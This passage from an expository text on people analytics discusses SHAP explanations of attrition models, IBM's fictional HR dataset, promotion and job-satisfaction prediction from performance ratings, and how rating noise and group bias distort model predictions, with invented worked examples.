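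### Explaining a prediction

Managers want to know why a model has flagged an employee. A common tool for this is SHAP, which divides the difference between that employee's prediction and the average prediction among the features. It estimates each feature's contribution as the change in the prediction when that feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added.

In the invented logistic regression from Ruth's example, if the features are independent, feature $j$ contributes its weight times its distance from the average, $b_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$, to the score $z$. Suppose the average change in rating is 0. The average rank is 0.5 by definition. An employee with average features has a $z$ of −1.8, or a 14% chance of quitting. In March 2025, Ruth's rating had fallen by 0.5, which contributes $-0.8 \times -0.5 = 0.4$. Her rank of 0.25 was 0.25 below average, which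 contributes $-1.2 \times -0.25 = 0.3$. Together they raise $z$ to −1.1 and her predicted chance of quitting to 25%.

These SHAP values show how the model arrived at Ruth's predicted risk, not why she might leave. If she were thinking of leaving because of a long commute, SHAP would still attribute her whole excess risk to her ratings, because the model has no information about commuting. The values are also harder to interpret when features are related. A fall in someone's score, a low rank and a small raise tend to occur together, and how SHAP divides the credit among them depends partly on how the analyst set up the calculation. A low SHAP value for the rating might only mean that the raise already carries the same information.

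A SHAP contribution also does not show what would happen if the employer changed something. In the Italian study, the SHAP analysis of one employee without a retention incentive linked having one to a higher risk of leaving. Manafi Varkiani and colleagues explain that the company offered these incentives to people it already expected to leave, and often left expired ones on file. The link is therefore not evidence that the incentives drive people away. Manafi Varkiani and colleagues also suggest raising the same employee's premium because larger premiums lowered his predicted risk. This too treats a link as cause and effect, because the company paid premiums for hitting targets and a larger payment would not make him someone who hits them.

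Heidemann and colleagues report further criticism that such explanations can be unstable and misleading. They consider the explanations useful for checking how a complex model behaves overall, but advise caution in using them to justify decisions about individuals.

### IBM's fictional employees

Companies rarely share personnel records, so many researchers use a public file of fictional employees that IBM created to demonstrate its analytics software. The file has 1,470 rows and 35 columns, including a performance rating, and lists 237 employees as having left. *Can Large Language Model Predict Employee Attrition?* (2024) is one paper that uses it. tidymodels' *Job attrition*, the documentation for a copy of the file, quotes IBM's description of it as "a fictional data set", and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in fairness research, also describes it as fictional.

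The rating column is particularly uninformative. According to OpenML's *IBM-HR-Analytics-Employee-Attrition--Performance* (2022), the scale has four levels, from 1 ("low") to 4 ("outstanding"), but only the top two occur. *Interactive Data Profiling of Task 3* (2023), a statistical summary of the file, reports 1,244 employees rated 3 and 226 rated 4. Two employees chosen at random have the same rating 74% of the time, more often than in any workforce in the six-firm study. Nobody has a low rating, so the file cannot be used to test whether poor performers leave, the question on which evidence from real firms is strongest.

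Even the difference between a rating of 3 and a rating of 4 seems to repeat information in the raise column. The same summary shows that 226 employees got a raise of 20% or more, exactly the number rated 4. In the ten rows that tidymodels prints, everyone with a raise of at least 20% is rated 4 and everyone else is rated 3. Whoever built the file apparently derived one column from the other. If so, the rating adds no information to a model that already includes the raise.

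One analyst's notebook, *IBM HR Analytics*, found no appreciable difference in attrition between higher-rated and lower-rated employees. IBM's staff made up the data, so this result reflects only how they did it and is not evidence that ratings fail to help predict quits in real firms. The AI Governance Lab's *Datasheet — RetainIQ Training Data (IBM HR Attrition)* notes that the patterns are "designed, not observed", and that nobody has documented how the file's creators decided which employees would leave. A model with 95% accuracy on this file has largely learned their method, which gives an employer no reason to keep or drop real ratings as a predictor.

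## Predicting promotion and career progression

Unlike a resignation, a promotion is mostly the employer's decision. A model trained on past promotions therefore predicts whom the firm will promote if it keeps choosing in the same way. Employers often want to know who would do well in the higher job, and it's easy to mistake the model's prediction for an answer to that question.

Suppose Ruth Adler's insurer needs new team leaders. Let $P$ be 1 if the insurer promotes an employee and 0 if it doesn't, and let $M$ be how well the employee would lead a team if promoted. Given the employee's features $x$, one model estimates the probability of promotion, $\Pr(P=1 \mid x)$, and another estimates expected performance as a team leader, $E[M \mid x]$. If the insurer tends to promote fast claims handlers who then make impatient team leaders, the two models will rank employees in nearly opposite orders.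 The personnel system records $P$ for everyone, but it has evidence on $M$ only for people the insurer promoted.

Researchers also confuse predicting promotions with judging employees' potential, though a model can predict promotions perfectly without judging potential accurately. Qin and colleagues, for example, survey models that mostly predict recorded promotions, then write that such methods "could accurately judge the development potential of employees".

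### Ratings in the promotion rules

Ratings predict promotion partly because employers use them to decide whom to promote, as at the Chinese firm with its top-half requirement. US federal agencies can't give employees a career-ladder promotion (a step to the next planned grade in the same line of work) unless their current rating is at least "Fully Successful", according to FindLaw's *Eligibility for career ladder promotion* (2025). A lower rating on even one critical part of the job also rules out promotion if that part is critical at the next grade. A model trained on an agency's records would find that nobody rated below "Fully Successful" gets a career-ladder promotion, which is already clear from the regulation.

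A rule like this can inflate a model's AUC. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, half of them below the required rating, and promotes 10 of the other 50 by lottery. A model that contains only the rule ranks each promoted employee above the 50 ineligible ones and level with the 40 eligible ones who weren't promoted. If a tie counts as half, the model's AUC is $(50 + 20)/90$, or 78%. Among eligible employees alone, its AUC would be 50%, the same as guessing, because it ranks them all equally.

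Even where no written rule exists, the same people may still decide ratings and promotions together. *Promotion Decisions and the Adoption of Explicit Potential Assessment* (Grabner, Künneke and Moers, 2025) describes an international professional service firm where a calibration committee set everyone's final rating and then compared the promotion candidates at each rank. The firm decided in advance roughly how many people it would promote, depending on business conditions. Its promotion rate fell from 30.4% in 2011 to 20.8% in 2012, so a model trained on the earlier year would have predicted too many promotions in the later one, even if it had ranked the candidates correctly. Qin and colleagues note that most promotion models ignore such quotas and treat each employee separately, although companies compare candidates with one another.

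### Methods, from one year to whole careers

Most analysts treat promotion as a yes-or-no label for whether the firm promoted an employee within a set period, and predict it with the same methods they use for quits, such as logistic regression and random forests. Qin and colleagues report that most machine-learning methods predict promotion with over 90% accuracy, but that level is easy to reach when few employees are promoted. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) describes a promotion dataset of 54,808 rows in which the previous year's rating is one of the features. Only about 8.5% of the employees were promoted, so a model that predicts no promotions is right about 91.5% of the time.

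The previous year's rating is missing for about 7.5% of the rows in that dataset, perhaps because many of those employees were new. An analyst who fills the gaps with the average rating would treat any newcomers as average performers. Promotion rates also differ by gender, department, region and recruitment channel. If some of those differences were unfair, the promotion records contain label bias.

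Ratings are often not the main predictor. According to Nosratabadi and colleagues, Long and others built a random forest for a Chinese state-owned enterprise and found that the factors affecting promotion were years of experience, number of positions held and current seniority. Qin and colleagues report that another group found employees' work interactions and online social connections to be strong predictors.

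A yes-or-no label treats someone whom the firm promotes in month 13 like someone it never promotes. Survival models avoid this by predicting the time until promotion. If $h_t$ is the chance of promotion in year $t$ for someone who has not yet had one, then

$$\Pr(\text{promoted within } T \text{ years}) = 1 - (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_T)$$

If Ruth's chances of promotion in each of the next three years are 5%, 10% and 20%, she has a 32% chance of promotion within three years. People who leave before being promoted drop out of the calculation when they go, just as people who leave for reasons other than quitting do in the survival models of quitting. This works well if leavers had the same prospects as similar people who stayed. If people leave because they can see they won't be promoted, the model will overestimate the chances of the rest.

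*Prospecting the career development of talents* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2017) is an early example. It presents the model mentioned earlier, which combined appraisals with profiles and reporting lines. The model divides time into intervals and predicts an employee's relative level in the organisation at each one. Li and colleagues fitted these predictions jointly, so that patterns found in one interval could improve predictions for the others, and used the order of the levels to reduce errors.

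More recent models treat a career as a sequence of jobs, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. *CAREER* (2022) uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to predict whether a person will change occupation and, if so, to which one. According to *LABOR-LLM* (2024), its developers first trained it on 24 million career histories from résumés, then adjusted it with smaller but representative surveys. *LABOR-LLM* adapts general-purpose language models to the same task. *STEP* (Johary, Bied and colleagues, 2026) adds the time between jobs and the person's level of education, and ranks possible next occupations by likelihood. It outperformed earlier models on four sets of career histories.

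None of these sequence models uses internal ratings, because résumés and public surveys don't contain them. They also have a different target, someone's next occupation, which may be a promotion, a sideways move or a job with another employer. Such a model could show that claims handlers often become underwriters, but Ruth's insurer couldn't use it to predict how good a team leader she would be, because a job history rarely records how well someone did each job.

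### Do the best sellers make the best managers?

In 1969 Laurence Peter and Raymond Hull published a satirical book claiming that "in a hierarchy, every employee tends to rise to his level of incompetence". Economists now use "Peter Principle" for the milder idea that firms promote people who excel in their current job ahead of people who would make better managers.

In *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019), Benson, Li and Shue tested this with records from a company that sells software for tracking sales and commissions. The records covered 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms from 2005 to 2011, and 1,553 of those workers became managers. Sales figures offer a cleaner test than ratings because they don't include a supervisor's judgement.

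High sales strongly predicted promotion. A worker who sold twice as much as a colleague at the same firm was 32% more likely to be promoted in a given month. Even at the same level of sales, being the team's top seller added 0.66 percentage points to the monthly chance of promotion, which averaged 0.23%.

Benson and colleagues measured how good the new managers were by estimating each one's effect on subordinates' sales, using much the same method that Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange applied to ratings at the Scandinavian firm. By this measure, managers who had sold more before promotion were worse at managing. A doubling of a manager's earlier sales was associated with a 6.1% fall in each subordinate's sales after the promotion. For a typical team of five subordinates, that adds up to almost a third of one person's sales.

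The estimate is imprecise and barely distinguishable from zero. But the fall was slightly larger, about 7.3%, among managers who took over an entirely new team, so it probably doesn't come from old teammates' sales returning to normal after a good year. Benson and colleagues also considered whether former star sellers were making sales that their staff would otherwise have made, but the pattern held even when they credited all of the managers' recorded sales to their subordinates.

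### The people the firm passed over

Even if the 6.1% estimate were precise, it would not show that the firms chose badly, because Benson and colleagues could observe managerial performance only among people the firms had promoted. Mediocre sellers who became managers usually had some other strength, which the mediocre sellers who were not promoted may have lacked.

Success rates among promoted employees can give a misleading picture of how well ratings predict success. In an invented example, an insurer has 100 claims handlers with high ratings and 100 with low ones. Fifty of the high-rated group and 30 of the low-rated group would succeed as team leaders. The insurer promotes 40 high-rated people on their ratings alone, and 20 succeed. It promotes only 10 low-rated people, all of whom had impressed someone by running a difficult project, and 8 succeed.

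| | Promoted | Succeeded | Passed over | Would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High rating | 40 | 20 (50%) | 60 | 30 (50%) |
| Low rating | 10 | 8 (80%) | 90 | 22 (24%) |

Nobody can observe the last column. A model trained on the 50 promoted people, with the rating as its only feature, will predict that low-rated people succeed 80% of the time. Testing it on other promoted people won't reveal the problem, because the insurer chose them in the same way. If the insurer follows the model and promotes from the 90 low-rated people it had passed over, about three in four of those promoted will fail. It would have done twice as well by promoting from the high-rated people it had passed over.

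Recording who ran the difficult projects would solve the problem in this example, but much of what managers know about candidates is never recorded. The same problem affects hiring. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) began with 258,527 applications to a Fortune 500 firm, but could compare its algorithm's scores with later promotions for only 233 people, all of whom the firm had hired.

Benson and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing marginal candidates, as they later did at the American retailer. Here, marginal candidates were people promoted to manager only because their firm happened to be promoting many people that month. If a firm cares only about getting good managers, its marginal candidates should be equally good whether they were strong or weak sellers. But those from the top third of sellers were much worse managers than those from the bottom third. The estimated gap was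 1.1 on a logarithmic scale, which would mean the same subordinate sold about three times as much under the weaker seller. That figure is implausibly large, and the estimate for the bottom third was especially uncertain, but differences across the three groups as large as those observed would be unlikely to arise by chance ($p = .004$). The firms seem to have held top sellers to a lower standard when choosing managers.

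Benson and colleagues estimate that promoting workers purely for managerial quality would have made the average new manager 30% better, measured by subordinates' sales. This estimate is less reliable than the comparison of marginal candidates because it relies on predictions of how people who never managed anyone would have performed as managers.

The firms may have had good reason to promote their best sellers, because the hope of promotion gives sales workers a reason to sell, and a firm that promoted mediocre sellers might lose some of their effort. Firms put less weight on sales where managers ran large teams or where commissions already rewarded selling well, as one would expect if they were weighing the harm done by poor managers against the value of the incentive. The data also cover only accepted promotions, so some weak sellers may have moved up because a top seller declined, though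 Benson and colleagues found no evidence that this explained their results.

An analyst looking for better predictors might try collaboration. Sales workers who shared credit with more colleagues tended to become better managers, yet firms were less likely to promote them than workers who always sold alone. This evidence is only suggestive, because the collaborators' advantage was not statistically significant among marginal candidates. Workers who knew that collaboration counted could also easily game the measure by putting a friend's name on their sales.

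### A firm that started rating potential

Sales are a narrow measure, and a supervisor's rating of potential is supposed to capture what sales leave out. Grabner and colleagues studied a professional service firm that introduced such ratings in 2013, which makes it possible to compare promotions before and after.

Until then, each employee had one overall performance rating from 1 to 5. The committee discussed qualities such as leadership when choosing whom to promote, but did not score them. Under the new system, supervisors also answered a questionnaire about each employee's aspiration, engagement and ability, and the committee used the answers to rate the employee's potential as low, medium or high. The two ratings determined the employee's place on a nine-box grid. Grabner and colleagues had 7,709 yearly records on 3,618 employees from 2010 to 2015. The records did not cover employees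 at the lowest rank, who were still rated under the old system.

Potential ratings soon mattered more for promotion than performance ratings. A potential rating one level higher raised an employee's chance of promotion by 11 percentage points, while a performance rating one point higher raised it by 6.6. The two ratings varied about equally across employees, so the comparison is fair. The firm promoted 17% of the employees who ranked in the bottom half for likelihood of promotion under the old pattern of promotions but in the top half under the new one. It promoted 2.5% of those who ranked in the top half under the old pattern but in the bottom half under the new one.

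The people promoted under the new system did worse, with an average performance rating of 3.41 in their first year in the new job, compared with 3.61 for those promoted under the old system. Part of this fall could reflect stricter rating, since average ratings across the firm also fell. But the fall was 0.135 points larger than among employees who stayed in the same job. It was also 0.09 points larger than among assistants, the lowest rank, whom the firm continued to promote without potential ratings.

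Grabner and colleagues also borrowed the marginal-candidate method. They reasoned that if the change came from choosing worse people, it shouldn't affect people who owed their promotion to a year with many openings. Those people's ratings were indeed nearly the same in both periods (3.30 and 3.32), but the difference has a standard error of 0.46, so the test could easily have missed a fall of 0.20. The comparisons with other employees are better evidence that the quality of promotions fell, though they all rely on ratings because the firm had no objective measure of performance.

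Grabner and colleagues argue that the potential ratings led to worse choices because they didn't contain the information the firm thought they did. The table shows how much higher an employee's performance rating was the next year for each extra point of the rating in the first column, with standard errors in brackets.

| Rating this year | Stayed in the same job | Promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.48 (0.04) | 0.25 (0.06) |
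| Potential | 0.19 (0.04) | 0.12 (0.08) |
| Potential, from supervisors who spread out their ratings | 0.27 (0.07) | 0.25 (0.13) |
| Potential, from supervisors who gave similar ratings to everyone | 0.31 (0.08) | −0.26 (0.16) |

Performance ratings predicted later performance about half as well in a new job as in the same job, which is a good reason to want a separate measure of potential. But the potential ratings were meant to predict performance after a promotion, and they clearly predicted performance only for people who stayed in the same job.

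That reading is a little too harsh. The figures of 0.19 and 0.12 don't differ significantly, so the data don't show that potential ratings worked less well for promoted people. The insurer's problem from the invented example also applies. Someone the firm promoted despite a low potential rating probably had other strengths, and her success would make the rating look less useful than it was.

The evidence for a difference between supervisors is more convincing. Among promoted people, potential ratings predicted later performance better when they came from supervisors who distinguished clearly between their staff than when they came from supervisors who rated everyone much alike. Performance also fell more after promotion among the second group's staff, by 0.33 points compared with 0.11. The firm gave both groups' potential ratings the same weight.

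Potential ratings helped predict performance at the American retailer, although they understated women's performance. A firm that wants to use them in a model should therefore test them on its own promoted staff, and could give less weight to ratings from supervisors who barely distinguish between people. However, Grabner and colleagues warn that supervisors who expect the firm to discount their ratings have even less reason to take care over them.

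## Predicting job satisfaction

Job satisfaction is how good or bad an employee considers her job to be, so to measure it somebody has to ask her.

### Asking employees

Some surveys measure job satisfaction with a single question. In the German Socio-Economic Panel, which interviews the same people every year, participants answer "How satisfied are you with your job?" on a scale from 0 to 10. Among the employees studied in *Performance Appraisals and Job Satisfaction* (Kampkötter, 2014), the average answer was 7.0, with a standard deviation of 1.95. Longer questionnaires have separate questions about aspects of the job, such as pay, colleagues and supervision, and combine the answers.

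Many employers measure something slightly different from job satisfaction. Engagement surveys ask about the energy and involvement that people bring to their work. The employee net promoter score is based on how likely staff say they are to recommend their employer. *Understanding Employee Turnover Intentions using Machine Learning* (Bharath, 2025) describes it as an adaptation from research on customer loyalty. The score is usually the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below, so it describes a group and not a person. Someone can be absorbed in her work and still resent her pay, so a model trained on engagement scores may predict satisfaction poorly.

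Employers often promise anonymity in job satisfaction surveys because people may not criticise their boss if the boss could find out. The analyst may then get only an average for each department.

Many people also don't answer surveys about job satisfaction. *The relation between employees' self-evaluations of performance and job satisfaction* (Grund and Soboll, 2025) used a yearly survey of managers and professionals in the German chemical industry. Only 20% to 24% of those invited respond, although their answers go to their professional association and not to their employer.

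Missing answers distort predictions most when an employee's decision to answer depends on satisfaction itself. Suppose 600 of 1,000 employees are satisfied and 30% of them answer, while only 15% of the 400 dissatisfied employees do. The employer receives 240 answers, 75% of them from satisfied employees, although only 60% of the workforce is satisfied. A model trained on those answers would overestimate satisfaction across the workforce.

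An employer with performance ratings for 4,000 people but usable job satisfaction survey answers from only 1,000 of them might well use the ratings to estimate how satisfied the other 3,000 are.

### The correlation with performance

*The Job Satisfaction-Job Performance Relationship* (Judge, Thoresen and colleagues, 2001), a meta-analysis, is the main evidence on whether performance ratings could predict job satisfaction. It pooled 312 samples with more than 54,000 people, and most of the samples measured performance by supervisors' ratings. The average correlation between satisfaction and performance was .18, or .30 after correction for unreliable measurement.

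The correction estimates what the correlation would be if researchers could measure both things perfectly. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With the average reliabilities of .74 for satisfaction and .52 for performance,

$$\frac{.18}{\sqrt{.74 \times .52}} = .29$$

Judge and colleagues corrected the correlation between job satisfaction and job performance for measurement error in each study separately, and obtained an average of .30. They used the older estimate of interrater reliability, .52. With the newer estimate of .65, the corrected correlation would be about .26.

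Before 2001 most researchers thought the relationship was weaker. In an influential 1985 meta-analysis, Iaffaldano and Muchinsky estimated the corrected correlation at .17 and called the link "illusory". But they had averaged the correlations for separate facets, such as satisfaction with pay, which understates the correlation for satisfaction as a whole. If five facets each correlate .13 with performance and .4 with one another, their sum correlates .18 with performance, because some of what is specific to each facet cancels out in the sum.

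Judge and colleagues estimated that the corrected correlation of job satisfaction with performance lies between .03 and .57 in 80% of settings. It averaged .52 in highly complex jobs and .29 in others, perhaps because people in complex jobs have more freedom to let their feelings affect their work. Complexity doesn't explain all of the variation, since the correlation was only .19 for nurses and .26 for accountants.

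The corrected correlation between job satisfaction and performance was nearly as high for objective records (.26) as for supervisors' ratings (.30), and the difference was not statistically significant. So the link probably doesn't exist only in supervisors' opinions. Intentions to quit, by contrast, correlated with ratings but hardly at all with objective measures.

### Does satisfaction improve work, or work improve satisfaction?

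Satisfied people might work harder. Good work might also bring raises, praise and a sense of achievement, which make people satisfied. If rewards matter, satisfaction and performance should be more strongly correlated where pay depends on performance. Judge and colleagues cite a review by Podsakoff and Williams that found an average correlation of .27 in studies where rewards followed performance and .17 in studies where they did not.

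Panel studies, which measure the same people at least twice, offer a more direct test. Riketta (2008), in *The Causal Relation Between Job Attitudes and Performance*, pooled 16 of them, 14 of which measured satisfaction. To see whether satisfaction improves later work, he compared people who had performed equally well at the start:

$$\text{performance}_2 = b_1 \times \text{satisfaction}_1 + b_2 \times \text{performance}_1 + e$$

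Satisfaction correlated .14 with later performance. But it already correlated .17 with performance at the start, and earlier performance correlated .63 with later performance. When all the variables have the same spread, these three figures determine the effect of satisfaction:

$$b_1 = \frac{.14 - .17 \times .63}{1 - .17^2} = .03$$

Most of the .14 arises because satisfied people were already performing better. The same calculation in the other direction gives an effect of .00 for performance on later satisfaction. Neither result suggests that changing one would change the other much.

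Long gaps between measurements may hide some effects. In the four samples that measured satisfaction and performance of assigned tasks no more than six months apart, the effect of satisfaction on performance was .10. If bonuses for good performance please employees for three months, a survey during that time would show a correlation between performance and satisfaction, but a survey a year later would miss the effect.

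Good performance was followed by slightly lower satisfaction seven to twelve months later (−.08). Riketta suggests that strong performers may have waited for a reward and given up hope of getting one, but advises replication because the effect is small and comes from six studies.

### Personality and supervisors

Satisfaction and performance could also be correlated because something else raises both. *Maybe more satisfied employees don't perform better after all* by Jarrett (2007) describes an analysis by the psychologist Nathan Bowling. The link weakened only slightly when Bowling accounted for general personality traits, but almost disappeared when he accounted for organisation-based self-esteem, which questionnaires measure with statements such as "I count around here".

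That is weaker evidence for personality than it seems. People may feel that they matter because they have just had a good review. If so, controlling for that feeling hides one way that good work, or a good rating, makes people satisfied.

Ordinary self-esteem can't by itself explain much of the .30 correlation between job satisfaction and performance. Krauss and Orth (2022) cite a meta-analysis in which self-esteem correlated .26 with both. A shared cause of that strength would produce a correlation of only $.26 \times .26 = .07$ between them. To produce the whole .30, self-esteem would need to correlate about .55 with each.

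A broader set of causes explains more of the link between job satisfaction and performance. *Job satisfaction and job performance*, a later meta-analysis, controlled for several personality traits, cognitive ability and job complexity, and the correlation fell from .30 to .16. Roughly half of the link may therefore come from these factors.

A good supervisor could also raise both satisfaction and performance. At the Scandinavian service firm, employees were more satisfied with supervisors who gave high ratings, and those supervisors' teams performed better. Judge and colleagues also mention a study in which the correlation between satisfaction and performance was no longer statistically significant once the researcher accounted for trust in management.

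An analyst predicting job satisfaction might do better to include the average rating each supervisor gives as a separate feature than to subtract it from employees' scores.

### Being appraised

An appraisal can affect satisfaction regardless of the quality of the employee's work. Kampkötter followed about 12,600 German employees through surveys in 2004, 2008 and 2011, which asked whether a superior regularly assessed their performance. He compared each person's satisfaction in years with and without an appraisal, so lasting differences between people, such as a cheerful temperament, could not explain the link between appraisals and satisfaction.

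Appraisals that affected pay or promotion raised job satisfaction by about 1.3%, or 0.09 points on a ten-point scale, and satisfaction with income by 2.4%. Appraisals with no such consequences had no clear effect on average, but they lowered satisfaction among people who were especially open to new experiences and among those who believed strongly that they controlled their own lives.

The effect also differs between groups. *Performance Appraisal and Job Satisfaction for Workers Without and With Disabilities*, which used data up to 2016 from the same German survey, found that men with disabilities were less likely to be satisfied when appraisals affected their pay or promotion.

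Simple comparisons between people suggest a much larger benefit from appraisals. Grund and Nießen (2025), in *The Moderating Role of Job Autonomy*, found a correlation of .14 between being appraised and job satisfaction in another German survey. About half of the employees had appraisals, so the correlation corresponds to a gap between the two groups of roughly half a point on the ten-point scale, over five times Kampkötter's estimate. Much of the gap probably reflects other differences between the people and firms that have appraisals and those that don't. The link was clearest among employees with moderate freedom to make their own decisions, and weaker among those with little or a lot.

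None of these surveys recorded the rating itself, so they can show whether employees like having appraisals, but not whether an employee rated 4 is happier than one rated 3.

### Ratings that fall short

A rating of 4 may please someone who expected a 3 and disappoint someone who expected a 5. Disappointment should be common, because people tend to think well of their own work and their self-ratings correlate only .22 with supervisors' ratings. Grund and Soboll asked managers how their performance compared with that of their colleagues. The last column shows how each manager's satisfaction differed from years when the same manager answered "similar".

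| Own performance compared with colleagues' | Share of answers | Average satisfaction (0–10) | Difference for the same manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 3% | 5.9 | −0.57 |
| Similar | 38% | 6.8 | 0 |
| Somewhat higher | 41% | 7.0 | +0.14 |
| Much higher | 18% | 6.6 | +0.05 |

Managers were clearly less satisfied when they thought they were doing worse than their colleagues. But there was no statistically significant difference in their satisfaction between when they thought they were doing much better and when they thought they were doing about as well.

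Accounting for pay barely changed the results, although Grund and Soboll had suspected that people with a very high opinion of their work would feel underpaid. They suggest other explanations, including boredom, weak colleagues and broken promises of promotion.

A disappointing rating could be another, but they had no supervisors' ratings to test this. They do cite earlier research suggesting that people may see feedback as unfair or useless when it differs from their own view. An employer that keeps self-reviews could include in a model the gap between an employee's self-rating and her supervisor's rating, which might predict dissatisfaction better than the supervisor's rating alone.

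### Inferring satisfaction from a rating

No published study seems to have predicted individual employees' satisfaction from supervisors' ratings in real personnel records and reported the accuracy on new cases. Some studies predict satisfaction from artificial or public demonstration data, which have the same weakness as IBM's data on fictional employees. Others, like Bharath's, use satisfaction to predict intentions to quit.

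Grund and Soboll's data suggest that job satisfaction is hard to predict. Their regression of satisfaction on managers' self-evaluations, age, gender, education, level, area of work and survey year accounted for only 2.1% of the variance, even among the people used to fit it. They did not design it for prediction, and a more flexible model with more features might do better, but an employer would have most of the features they used on file.

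Based on the meta-analysis, a supervisor's rating could account for roughly 3% of the variance in job satisfaction. This share is the square of the correlation, which is .18 for real ratings and survey answers. Even with perfect measures of satisfaction and performance, which no employer has, the correlation would be .30 and the share only 9%.

Suppose satisfaction at Ruth's insurer has the same average and spread as in Kampkötter's sample. Her rating of 3.4 is half a standard deviation below average, so her predicted satisfaction is

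$$7.0 - 0.18 \times 0.5 \times 1.95 = 6.8$$

Tom's rating of 4.4 is two standard deviations above average, and his predicted satisfaction is 7.7. If both measures follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people with Ruth's rating have satisfaction scores between 4.9 and 8.7, and about two-thirds of those with Tom's rating have scores between 5.8 and 9.6. Knowing the rating reduces the typical prediction error only from 1.95 points to 1.92.

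Ratings work little better for ranking employees by satisfaction. The higher-rated of two randomly chosen employees would be the more satisfied one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the insurer assumed that the lowest-rated fifth of its staff were also the least satisfied fifth, it would be correct for about 28% of them, whereas picking names at random would be correct for 20%.

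An employee's past answer to a job satisfaction survey predicts later satisfaction far better than a performance rating does. In Riketta's panel studies, satisfaction at the first and second measurements correlated .75 after correction for unreliability. The uncorrected correlations in individual studies ranged from .45 to .73. When earlier satisfaction was included in the prediction, performance added nothing to it on average.

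## How errors in ratings pass through a model

An error in a rating can distort a prediction badly or hardly at all, depending on where the error came from and which outcome the model learns to predict. To follow an error through a model, it helps to split the rating $R$ into four parts:

$$R = T + G + S + E$$

$T$ is true performance. $G$ is the group shift, the amount by which supervisors over- or underrate everyone in the employee's group. $S$ is the strategic shift, the amount the rater adds or subtracts to serve his own aims. $E$ is noise, meaning luck, moods and any habits of the rater unrelated to the group or those aims.

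Suppose Ruth Adler's work in 2024 deserved a rating of 3.6. Supervisors underrate her group by 0.12, her own supervisor raised her rating by 0.10 because he wanted to keep her, and random error lowered it by 0.18. Her personnel file shows only the final rating, 3.4.

### Noise in a feature

Take noise alone first, so that $R = T + E$. Because $E$ is unrelated to both performance and the outcome $Y$, it doesn't change the covariance between rating and outcome. It does make the ratings more spread out, and this lowers the correlation:

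$$\operatorname{corr}(R,Y) = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(T,Y)}{\sigma_R\,\sigma_Y} = \operatorname{corr}(T,Y)\times\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_R} = \operatorname{corr}(T,Y)\times\sqrt{r}$$

Here $r$ is the reliability of the ratings. If performance truly correlates −.20 with quitting and $r$ is .65, the analyst will find a correlation of about −.16.

Khani and Liang (2019) explain in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* that error in the ratings shrinks the slope more than the correlation, because it multiplies the slope by $r$ and the correlation by $\sqrt{r}$. If each extra point of true performance lowered the chance of quitting by 10 percentage points and $r$ were 0.65, a linear model would estimate a drop of 6.5 percentage points per rating point. That estimate is right for prediction, since people whose ratings differ by one point differ in true performance by only 0.65 points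 on average. But a manager who reads it as the effect of performance will underestimate that effect.

Other features then absorb part of what the rating misses. Suppose the insurer also tests its staff on claims rules. Test scores correlate $\delta = .5$ with true performance and have no other connection with quitting. In a model that contained true performance, the test would get no weight. In a model with the noisy rating, its standardised weight is

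$$\frac{\rho\,\delta\,(1-r)}{1-r\delta^2} = \frac{-.20 \times .5 \times .35}{1-.65\times .25} = -.04$$

where $\rho$ is the true correlation of −.20. The rating's own weight is −.14, when true performance would have had −.20. The test makes the predictions better, because it contains information about performance that the rating lacks. The explanation gets worse, though. A SHAP chart would suggest that knowing the claims rules keeps people from quitting.

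Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with 120 simulated summer days on which heat raised both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Sales and deaths had a correlation of .49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the correlation, but controlling for people's own ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of .40, only reduced it to .33.

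More data makes the mistake more likely, because a small spurious weight is more likely to be statistically significant in a large sample. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate how often a variable with no effect of its own would pass the usual significance test, which should happen 5% of the time. With 300 people, correlations of .4 and a reliability of .8, it happens 9% of the time. With 30,000 people and correlations of only .2, it happens 25% of the time, or 76% if the reliability is .4. Very large employers therefore have more reason to doubt a finding that some feature matters "even after controlling for performance".

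Group membership can be the feature that absorbs the effect. Suppose employees over 45 perform 0.2 points better on average than younger ones, and age has no effect of its own on quitting. Khani and Liang show that in a linear model, the weight on group membership equals $(1-r)$ times the effect of performance times the gap between the groups. If the effect is 10 percentage points per point of performance, the predictions for an older and a younger employee who work equally well would differ by $0.35 \times 10 \times 0.2 = 0.7$ percentage points. If the analyst leaves out age, a stand-in such as years of service can take over part of the weight.

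Removing the stand-ins too would make the model treat everyone with the same rating alike, so it would overestimate the average risk of the older group and underestimate that of the younger one. When Khani and Liang added noise to real data on crime rates, law students and school pupils, the weight on group membership rose where the groups' averages differed. If two groups perform equally well on average and their ratings are equally noisy, noise alone does not cause the model to treat them differently.

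### A group shift in a feature

Now suppose two groups perform equally well, but supervisors rate the second group 0.3 standard deviations lower. At Ruth's insurer that would be 0.12 points, too little to notice in any one review. The insurer offers leadership training to everyone above a cutoff that admits 20% of the first group. If ratings follow a bell curve, the cutoff is 0.84 standard deviations above the first group's average and 1.14 above the second's, so it admits 12.7% of the second group. The second group's admission rate is therefore 0.63 times the first group's.

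The same shift matters more when the cutoff is stricter:

| Admitted from the first group | Admitted from the second group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38.2% | 0.76 |
| 20% | 12.7% | 0.63 |
| 5% | 2.6% | 0.52 |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.43 |

When a model uses other features besides the rating, less of the shift reaches the prediction, and the amount is proportional to the rating's weight. The effect also depends on how the analyst builds the features. The invented model for Ruth uses the change in her score and her rank in the team. If supervisors underrate her group by 0.12 every year, the error doesn't affect the change in her score, but it still lowers her rank wherever her colleagues belong to the other group.

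An analyst who knew the size of the shift could simply add it back. Unequal noise is harder to deal with. Garg, Li and Monachou (2020), in *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access*, show this for a university that estimates applicants' skill from scores with a different bias and a different amount of noise in each group. Applied to one rating, with an average performance of $\mu$ in both groups, their best estimate is

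$$\hat{T} = \mu + r_g\,(R - G - \mu)$$

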